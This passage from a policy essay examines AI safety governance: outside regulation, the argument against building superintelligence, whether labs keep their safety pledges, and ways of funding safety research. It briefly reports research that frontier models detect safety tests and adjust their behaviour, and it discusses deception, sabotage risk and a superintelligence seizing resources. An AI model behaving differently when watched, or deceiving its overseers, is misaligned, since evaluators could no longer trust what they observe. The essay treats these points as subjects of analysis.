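At present, then, no outsider has both a good view inside the labs and power over them. A law could fix that, but it couldn't make the tests reliable. According to research that Rost cites, frontier models recognise safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80 per cent and adjust their behaviour, and even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what it will do in real use. Internal teams face the same difficulty, but they can also watch a model doing ordinary work.

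Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think case-by-case approval would fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams reports their argument that companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". On the other side, Rost argues that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. Much therefore depends on the rule for unclear evidence. A regulator can cope with weak tests if it has to refuse approval in such cases and can withstand the pressure to grant it, but not if it has to prove danger before refusing.

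Public bodies, like internal safety teams, can lose their mandates, staff or funding. The UK institute's remit changed twice in 15 months, and the FDA has lost about 15 per cent of its workforce. In January 2025 an executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. InfoCom notes that Trump has warned against strict rules, so an agency with the powers Amodei proposes might answer to a president who didn't want it to use them. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than a ministerial decision or an executive order, but politicians can still withhold money from a regulator, much as a chief executive can withhold chips from a safety team.

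### Replacing safety teams or requiring them

People who call for outside control often don't say what should happen to the internal teams. The more radical answer is to replace them with outsiders. Public laboratories and licensed testers would examine each model, a regulator would decide whether to allow it, and the company would need only the engineers who build it.

Outside control could work for deciding whether to release a model, but it works badly for making the model safe. If a regulator refuses a model because it deceives its users, somebody has to find out why and change the training. A lab with no safety researchers could only retrain the model and hope the deception stopped. Government staff could do the work instead, but they would face the same conflict as any other outsider who has to judge a model they helped build.

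The other answer is that outside control should force companies to maintain strong internal teams. Airlines and nuclear plants employ their own safety staff, and a regulator can shut down the operator if those staff do a poor job. A law can require inputs, such as a minimum number of people or amount of compute, or it can require results. Amodei's plan, as Hot Air describes it, requires results and sets no safety budget.

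Requiring results could still do a lot to secure the safety team's budget. If a lab can't train its next model until it meets a safety requirement, its revenue depends on the safety team's work, and an executive who took away the team's chips would be delaying the product. Competition, which usually makes safety work look like a cost, would then give every lab a reason to fund it. The risk is that labs would generously fund whatever the regulator measures and neglect the rest, including long-term research on superintelligence, for which no good test exists.

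Only the first version would let the public do without internal teams, and it is less workable than the second. The second takes away company leaders' freedom to neglect those teams, but it relies on the teams for most of the safety work.

### The case for not building it

Both versions assume that somebody can make superintelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, believe that nobody can with anything like present methods. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody should build it. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

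1. Engineers don't design a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and no one can read the resulting goals from the numbers.
2. Those goals needn't match what the engineers rewarded. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced people who like sweet food enough to invent sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and it would be able to take them.
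4. Developers would get one try. They can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough. If they fail, no one will be left to correct the mistake.

If this is right, a bigger safety budget mostly pays for more experiments on systems too weak to settle the question. An auditor can confirm that a lab followed its procedures, but not that those procedures will work on a system nobody has built yet.

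The fourth step is the hardest to answer, and it would justify great caution even if the other steps were only fairly likely. But the conclusion that disaster is nearly certain depends on every step. Training makes today's models behave better, and some improvements carry over to larger models. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may be able to learn from systems close to the dangerous level. Much of the disagreement is about whether success with weaker systems is evidence about stronger ones, and no experiment on a weak system can fully settle that.

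Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be built safely, its benefits are very large, and authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safety was impossible. Mowshowitz replies in thezvi that Amodei never explains why he thinks safety is achievable, or how he would find out that it wasn't.

Some politicians want a ban too. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, and Hot Air says that one index places a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra. The same objection applies to Amodei's speed limit, and his answer is to cut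 off China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment and its remote use of data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to monitor large collections of advanced chips.

A ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to check than licensing based on how dangerous a model is, because inspectors can count chips. As Rost points out, nobody can count an AI's abilities the way nuclear inspectors count centrifuges. Amodei prefers limits based on capability, and a limit on size would indeed have to fall as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Treaties can also fail, since any country may leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty with 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. If a ban held, no lab would need a team to control superintelligence, but the inspectors would need people who can recognise a disguised training run.

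## Whether companies keep their safety promises

A company may keep a safety promise, break it or openly change its terms. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell what happened, as with OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power. The differences matter, though critics of the labs often call every disappointing outcome a "broken promise". A fine might deter a company from breaking its word, but it would do nothing if the company could rewrite the promise first or if nobody could tell whether the company had kept it.

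### Promises to publish

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. About eighteen months later, eight of them still hadn't, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight were all three Chinese signatories and five companies from elsewhere. They plainly broke their promise, though keeping it would have taken little effort.

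The other twelve companies published their frameworks as promised, but Stelling and colleagues found their commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies keep them. The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted all its peers' leading practices would score 54 per cent on their scale, three times the median. So the companies could have written much firmer frameworks without inventing anything new.

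Companies had also promised to report on the safety of new models. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Earlier, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a report that called it a frontier model. Google still hadn't published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available. Fortune reported that this violated commitments Google had made to the White House and in Seoul.

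Google's case looks like a breach, even if the report was only late, because people need to know a model's dangers when they start using it. OpenAI's case is less clear because the promise covered frontier models, and the company itself decided which models counted.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether AI companies keep their promises. It scores all 16 companies that signed a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

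The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an outside group attack its models to find flaws. For each company and indicator, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and journalism. Two researchers scored each of the 480 combinations separately, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

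The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The table gives the average for each commitment and the scores of four companies that train frontier models.

| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
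| Research societal risks and empower trust and safety teams | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

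The average score for protecting model weights is 17 per cent in the paper's summary and 23 per cent in its detailed results, which is poor in either case. The figures differ because the summary gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, a score of zero, while the detailed results give it 100 per cent.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a low score may only mean that a company disclosed little. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company might protect its weights very well but not say how, because describing its defences could help a thief.

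A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its promises, either. Anthropic and Cohere, another AI developer, got full credit on the four indicators for marking sound and images because they didn't produce any. Without those indicators, Cohere's score falls from 43 to 35 per cent and Anthropic's from 80 to 77. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for useful steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them.

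The scoring also required a lot of judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. If they had given the same proportion of points at random, they would have agreed about half the time. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, though OpenAI clearly disclosed more than Apple.

One indicator was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, the usual name for staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. The White House had never defined "empower", so Wang and colleagues devised their own test. A company got a point if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority or both. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, got the point. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't, despite coming first and second overall. They may have had powerful teams that they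 didn't describe.

The promises had some value. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. The eight companies that produced sound or images scored an average of 84 per cent for marking them, the best result on any commitment. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several people considered the commitments a good first step, since they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action. But the study can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, because a company that already attacked its own models to find flaws could earn points for that without doing anything new.

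### How many people work on safety

Head counts might be a simpler way to see whether a lab takes safety seriously. In March 2026, a Bloomberg columnist, whose article Mint republished, asked four labs how many people they had working on safety. The labs wouldn't say, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. It estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent.

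Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It counted people working on alignment, on security and on protecting users' mental health. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounty programmes and safety fellows on temporary contracts, so some people it counted may not have been regular employees. But it would have missed people who don't describe their work online, and security staff have good reasons not to.

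OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing the risks of advanced AI. It added that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. xAI didn't respond.

If the labs are right and Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true number would be 746, or 6.8 per cent of 11,000 employees. If it missed two-thirds, the number would be 1,119, or 10.2 per cent. Even then, about nine in ten employees would work on something other than safety.

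The estimate provides a rough baseline for judging later changes. If Anthropic had about 119 safety staff in March, moving more than 100 people to safety and security work later in the year was a very large change, but it was a much smaller one if the company had 500, and outsiders can't tell which number is closer to the truth. The estimate doesn't show that a tenth is too few, because a small team with enough chips can achieve a lot. The columnist notes that about a dozen people, in a workforce of roughly 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. The estimate also doesn't show that anyone broke a promise, because the columnist doesn't report that any of the labs had promised a particular number of safety staff.

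### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was the first lab to publish a frontier safety framework, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models improved faster than the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

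On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it released the new policy:

- **A pause by one lab might not make the world safer.** The lab that stopped would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.
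- **The thresholds were unclear.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Some of the safeguards were too hard for one company.** RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that full protection against the most capable governments' hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security services.

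*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives another of the company's reasons. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

These are good arguments against promising an unconditional pause. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. It says it had hoped that governments would see the danger and help to coordinate by the time the hardest safeguards were required. When they didn't, the company changed the promise before it became hard to keep. A promise to pause is easy to keep until the company has to pause, which is when outsiders most need the company to keep it.

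The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. Many people still believed the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

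They initially disliked the new policy but later came round to it. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent governments a strong warning, whereas a report that admits the risk is too high but defends the release would attract far less attention. But they hadn't really expected Anthropic to pause, and they think it's better for the company to admit it wouldn't than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour.

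Mowshowitz reaches a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but that openly breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. That seems right about integrity, but it does little for people who joined Anthropic, or argued against regulating it, because of the pledge.

Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and this is better evidence for Amodei's Race to the Top than his recruiting story. But Anthropic's influence could also weaken other labs' standards. Rost argues that when one lab lowers its standards, competition gives the others a reason to do the same, and Williams and Freund fear that companies will copy Anthropic's retreat without copying the reports it introduced to make up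 for it.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 didn't lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic still promises to maintain the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it introduced in May 2025. It also promises to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, though it says these goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic didn't promise a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for the goals, which Williams and Freund suggest it could have done at relatively little cost.

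A promise to delay survives in a narrower form. According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate the work of large, top research teams) in two situations:

1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead.
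2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, because one requires Anthropic to be safely ahead and the other requires all its competitors to be careful. In that situation, which is the race people worry about most, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

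A company can act cautiously even when its safety promises are weak. Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic postponed training its next model, though apparently neither commitment required it to. But nobody could have held the company to its policy if it had gone ahead.

### Smaller promises

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its safety policy, which makes its record unusually easy to follow. In October 2024, it admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step, and omitting these methods can make a model look less dangerous than it is. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic said these lapses posed minimal risk.

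It then relaxed some of the rules it had broken. It raised the maximum time between rounds of tests from three months to six, and replaced the required safety margin with a general instruction to estimate how much future models might improve. The company said, plausibly, that the three-month interval had led to rushed testing. Still, anyone who reads only the current policy would see a company meeting its standards and wouldn't know that it had relaxed them.

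A company can also change a promise shortly before it has to keep it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards it had promised to apply, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly change the risk that the standard addressed. It began applying ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic announced the change, but people who had relied on the older wording had little time to object. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether it is judged by the original standard or the revised one.

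Anthropic kept some of its promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, it reported that it had met two of its new safety goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. But launching a project is easier than getting results from it, and outsiders can't read the internal report.

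Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the policy since version 3.0. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July, it loosened its promise to show the complete risk reports to all staff with regular security clearance, and it now has to show them to only 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

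### What happened to OpenAI's other safety teams

OpenAI's safety teams have changed more often than Anthropic's policy. In October 2024, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as a person. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led this work, had resigned, partly because of limits on what he could publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. Obsolete reports that the team's members moved to other departments.

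In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of its Preparedness team, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. After splitting up the Preparedness team's work, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group now handled all the governance, and that the group's leaders would serve one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives.

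The senior staff overseeing safety at OpenAI also changed quickly. When the company created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five senior employees joined it alongside board members. Within a year, two of the five had left OpenAI and a third, Aleksander Mądry, had moved to other work.

A company that breaks up a safety team breaks a promise only if it had promised to keep the team, and the work may continue elsewhere. But each reorganisation makes it harder to check whether the company kept its promises, because the people who knew about them move on. Even employees can find this hard. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

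OpenAI also dropped a promise without drawing attention to it. It had promised to test versions of its models that it had trained further to be good at dangerous tasks, such as bioengineering. Such tests show what a determined misuser might get out of a model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the promise was missing from the new Preparedness Framework of April 2025. He was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the document, but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The new text was public, but people could discover the change only by comparing the two versions.

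Altman has defended changing course in general. The Decoder quotes him as saying that some people want a leader who is certain and never changes, but that "things change extremely quickly" in his field. In 2019 he warned that the full version of GPT-2, a model that looks harmless today, was too dangerous to release. A company that had bound itself to that judgement would have been wrong. But a company that changes course should announce and explain the change, which it can do however quickly its field moves.

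### What to expect of the promises made in 2026

The table sorts some of these promises by outcome.

| Promise | Outcome | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty companies would publish safety frameworks | Twelve kept it and eight broke it | They can look for the documents |
| Anthropic would test its models every three months | Broken by three days, then openly changed | Anthropic admitted it |
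| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind | Openly changed | Anthropic announced it |
| Anthropic would report on sabotage risks for models clearly better than Opus 4.5 | Kept for Opus 4.6 | They can read the report |
| OpenAI would test models trained to be good at dangerous tasks | Changed with little notice | A former employee compared the documents |
| Sixteen companies would empower trust and safety teams | Impossible to check in most cases | They don't |
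| OpenAI would spend 20 per cent of its computing power on aligning superintelligence | Impossible to check | They don't |

Seven promises are too few to calculate how often companies keep their word, and these were not chosen at random. Anthropic appears often partly because it publishes more about its own failures, which shouldn't count against it. Only two of the seven promises can't be checked, and they are the ones that come closest to guaranteeing a safety team resources or power.

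The White House accord of September 2026 will probably have the same problem, because it repeats the undefined word "empower" from 2023. Anyone scoring the new promise will have to make up a test, and companies can reasonably object that they never agreed to it.

Altman and Amodei also pledged that month to give outside safety evaluators early access to their companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. By November, OpenAI had agreed to give four organisations access. This is a better promise because it is easier to check. The evaluators will know whether they got access and what the company let them see. The harder test will be whether OpenAI invites them back after they publish findings that embarrass it.

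The same article reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. They didn't say by how much or compared with what, so almost any later pace could count as slower than the one they might otherwise have chosen.

Max Tegmark, an AI safety campaigner, welcomed the pledges but wants the companies to push for a law that makes them binding. Such a law would stop a company from rewriting its promises at will, but it wouldn't make a vague promise clearer. A judge deciding whether a lab had "empowered" its safety team would face the same difficulty as the researchers who scored the 2023 commitments, unless the law specified what the team was entitled to.

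## How funding for safety research could be made to last

A company has a financial reason to keep a spending promise only while breaking it would cost more than the same resources would earn elsewhere. Suppose a lab has promised to spend *x* dollars a year on safety research. It gains by keeping its word as long as

*R* + *S* + *pF* > *x*(*c* − *b*)

The left side is what the lab would lose by breaking the promise. *R* is the damage to its reputation, *S* is the harm from losing staff who care about the promise, and *pF* is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. The right side is what the lab would gain by moving the money. A dollar of capability work earns the lab *c*, and a dollar of safety work earns it *b*, for instance by making its product more reliable.

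In an example with invented numbers, a lab has promised to spend $1 billion a year on safety research. Breaking the promise would cost it $600 million: $300 million in reputation, $200 million in lost staff and $100 million in expected penalties (a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine). If a dollar earns $1.40 in capability work and $1 in safety work, the lab would gain only $400 million by switching, so it keeps the promise. It would break the promise if capability work earned more than $1.60 per dollar; at $1.80, for example, it would gain $800 million by switching.

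A promise to spend a fixed share of the budget also gets harder to keep as the lab grows, unless the cost of breaking it grows as well. If the budget doubles, *x* becomes $2 billion, and switching gains $800 million even at the old return of $1.40.

The returns to AI spending have risen steeply. According to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure. A year later, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion. Its revenue per dollar of this spending rose from about 50 cents to $1.82. These averages don't show what one more dollar of capability work would earn. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose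 to its rivals if the plan fails. A lab that believes this will put a very high value on *c*.

CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI will burn another $40 billion in 2027. A company using up cash this fast has a strong reason to cut work that won't bring in revenue soon.

The inequality assumes executives care only about money. Many also care about safety, which makes *b* larger, but then the funding lasts only as long as those executives stay. For funding to last longer, an arrangement has to change one of the inequality's terms or take the decision away from the lab. The main options differ in who pays and who can stop paying.

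| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can cut it | Does it grow with capability spending? | Compute or money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of research spending | The lab | The lab's leaders, unless a law sets the share | Yes | Either |
| Ring-fenced compute reserve | The lab | Whoever controls the chips | Only if the reserve is a share of all compute | Compute |
| Endowed foundation or trust | Donors, or a lab that gives up shares | The trustees, or a fall in the investments | Only indirectly, if it owns shares in labs | Mostly money |
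| Public grants and computers | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators | No | Both |
| Levy on developers | The labs | Legislators | Yes, if the levy is on compute | Money |
| Legal duty to resource safety | The lab | The lab, if the regulator lets it | Only if the regulator insists | Both |
| Shift of resources at a threshold | The lab, perhaps with a subsidy | Whoever sets the threshold | It starts when capabilities reach a set level | Both |

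### A fixed share of research spending

The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Science published in May 2024. The 25 researchers called on big technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use, a share they described as comparable to spending on capabilities.

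The paper gives a reason for spending much more on safety but no calculation to support the figure of a third. Its main evidence of neglect is an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Its list of work to fund includes understanding how models work and overseeing systems that can deceive their overseers, but also reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A lab could spend the full third on worthwhile work from this list and do nothing about controlling superintelligence.

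Giving safety a third of research and development compute would be a very large change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier lab's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that counted as research and development, a third of it would be about 24 per cent of the lab's compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes a safety share of 5 per cent in his model's starting scenario.

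Gan models two possible sources of the extra compute: capability research, which gets 50 per cent of the compute in his scenario, and customers, who get 45 per cent. Taking chips from customers gives them worse service now but doesn't change the pace of progress. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives, though everyone waits longer for the benefits. Research speed in the model is proportional to the square root of compute, so cutting the capability share from 50 to 40 per cent slows progress by about 11 per cent rather than 20. Gan finds that taking the chips from capability research does less harm if a lab already devotes as little of its compute to customers as the one with the 73 per cent figure.

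Gan also finds that a regulator who commits to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works loses little, provided that the safety work doesn't also make models more capable. This supports simple rules, but the model's inputs are partly guesses. When he assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, his main safety programme, paid for by customers, lowers it to 51 per cent. He is clear that these figures are consequences of a scenario, not estimates of the real danger.

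Safety funding set as a fixed share of a lab's research budget grows automatically with that budget, unlike an annual grant. But if the share is voluntary, the lab's leaders can drop it, and they have more reason to do so as the budget grows.

### A ring-fenced compute reserve

A safety team with a generous budget can still be short of chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, which means the safety team competes with paying customers for the same chips.

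Ring-fencing would set aside some of a lab's chips for safety research. A lab could sign a contract with a cloud provider for a set number of chip-hours a year, and give a separate group of trustees the sole right to release them. The contract would name the safety projects that qualify, the generation of chip and the delivery dates. If the lab's leaders couldn't use those chips for anything else, they would no longer be tempted to divert them to capability work for a higher return. OpenAI's 20 per cent promise included none of these safeguards.

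The delivery dates matter because, in Gan's model, it is better to spend safety compute early relative to customer compute. Knowledge gained in the first months reduces the risk in all the months that follow.

Reserved chips will sometimes sit idle between experiments. To use invented figures, if a reserve has 10,000 chips, half of them are idle on average and each could earn $2 an hour, the lab forgoes about $88 million a year. The lab could lend idle chips to its product teams, but once customers depend on them, taking them back means degrading a service that people pay for, so the reserve could slowly disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Short loans with automatic return dates would help.

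### Money held in trust

A foundation can keep funding research after the lab loses interest. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is by far the largest example. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. According to 凤凰网, that makes it the richest charity in the United States.

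It has given away very little of this so far, though the pace has picked up:

- **2024.** The foundation granted about $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, and $1 million for an AI safety fund that has since disbanded.
- **2025.** It granted about $41 million, nearly all of it to 208 community nonprofits. In October it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without a time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out.
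- **2026.** In March it pledged at least $1 billion within a year. By early December, 凤凰网 reports, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

The foundation seems on course to keep its one-year promise, but only a small part of the money is for making AI controllable. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. These cover biological threats, cybersecurity, effects on young people and the safety of AI models. An even split across these four areas would give model safety about $33 million, or 0.02 per cent of the foundation's assets. Other money goes to causes such as Alzheimer's research, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local organisations. These grants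 may be excellent, but they mean that the $25 billion should not be counted as a safety budget.

If the foundation paid out 5 per cent of its assets a year, it would give away more than $8 billion annually. It owns little besides OpenAI shares, so it would have to sell some of them to do so. That dependence is its main weakness as a source of safety funding, because its wealth would fall sharply if researchers showed that OpenAI's next model was too dangerous to build. The foundation and the company also share a chair, Bret Taylor. The foundation would be freer to fund research that might hurt OpenAI's share price if its trustees had no role at the company and its investments were more varied.

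A nonprofit's spending can fall sharply when a business takes over its work. WTOP News reports that the expenses of OpenAI's nonprofit fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its commercial subsidiary.

Anthropic may create a comparable endowment. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of the company's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". Those shares would be worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The fund's rules and the people who run it would determine how much of that goes to safety research.

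#### The precedent of nuclear decommissioning funds

American nuclear plants have a stricter kind of trust. Dismantling a reactor costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the owner has to pay after the plant has stopped earning money. Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required owners to show in advance that the money will be there. Most of them build up a trust fund while the plant is running. The owner doesn't control the fund, and the trustee can release money only for decommissioning. The owner must report the balance to the NRC at least every two years. A formula sets the minimum amount, which for a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, is $105 million in 1986 dollars, adjusted for the cost of labour, energy and waste burial.

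The scheme has prevented executives from spending tens of billions of dollars on other things, but it has fallen short in three ways.

The formula can underestimate costs. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared it with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors. For five of them, the formula covered 57 to 76 per cent of the estimated cost.

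The funds also depend on investments. After the 2008 crash, the NRC had to ask the owners of 18 plants how they would deal with their funds' losses.

Finally, the regulator can loosen the rules on what the fund may be spent on. When the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant closed in 2014, its decommissioning fund held about $665 million, and the estimated cost of decommissioning was $1.24 billion. The owner, Entergy, planned to leave the plant standing for decades while the fund grew. The NRC let Entergy use the fund to manage spent fuel, over Vermont's objections. A new owner later took over the plant and its fund and started dismantling much sooner than Entergy had planned.

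A lab could copy the outside trustee and restricted purpose of a reactor decommissioning fund almost unchanged. Building the fund up slowly would be a mistake, because a reactor owner needs the money at the end of the plant's life, while a safety team needs it before a dangerous model exists. The amount would also be harder to set, because nobody knows what solving alignment would cost, whereas engineers have dismantled reactors and know roughly what that costs.

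### Public grants and public computers

The Alignment Project, the largest public effort to fund alignment research outside the labs, has been small by the labs' standards. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in 2025 with a coalition that includes the Canadian and Australian governments, charities and several AI companies. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The project can also offer researchers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models.

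Some of this public money comes from the labs. OpenAI's contribution is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, according to the British government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI put the figure at $7.5 million and said it wanted to support independent work outside the labs because no single organisation could make advanced AI safe.

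£27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate those two figures imply. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 18 hours in the first half of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since most alignment grants pay for people and much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, but a grant of this size can't pay for experiments at the scale of a frontier lab.

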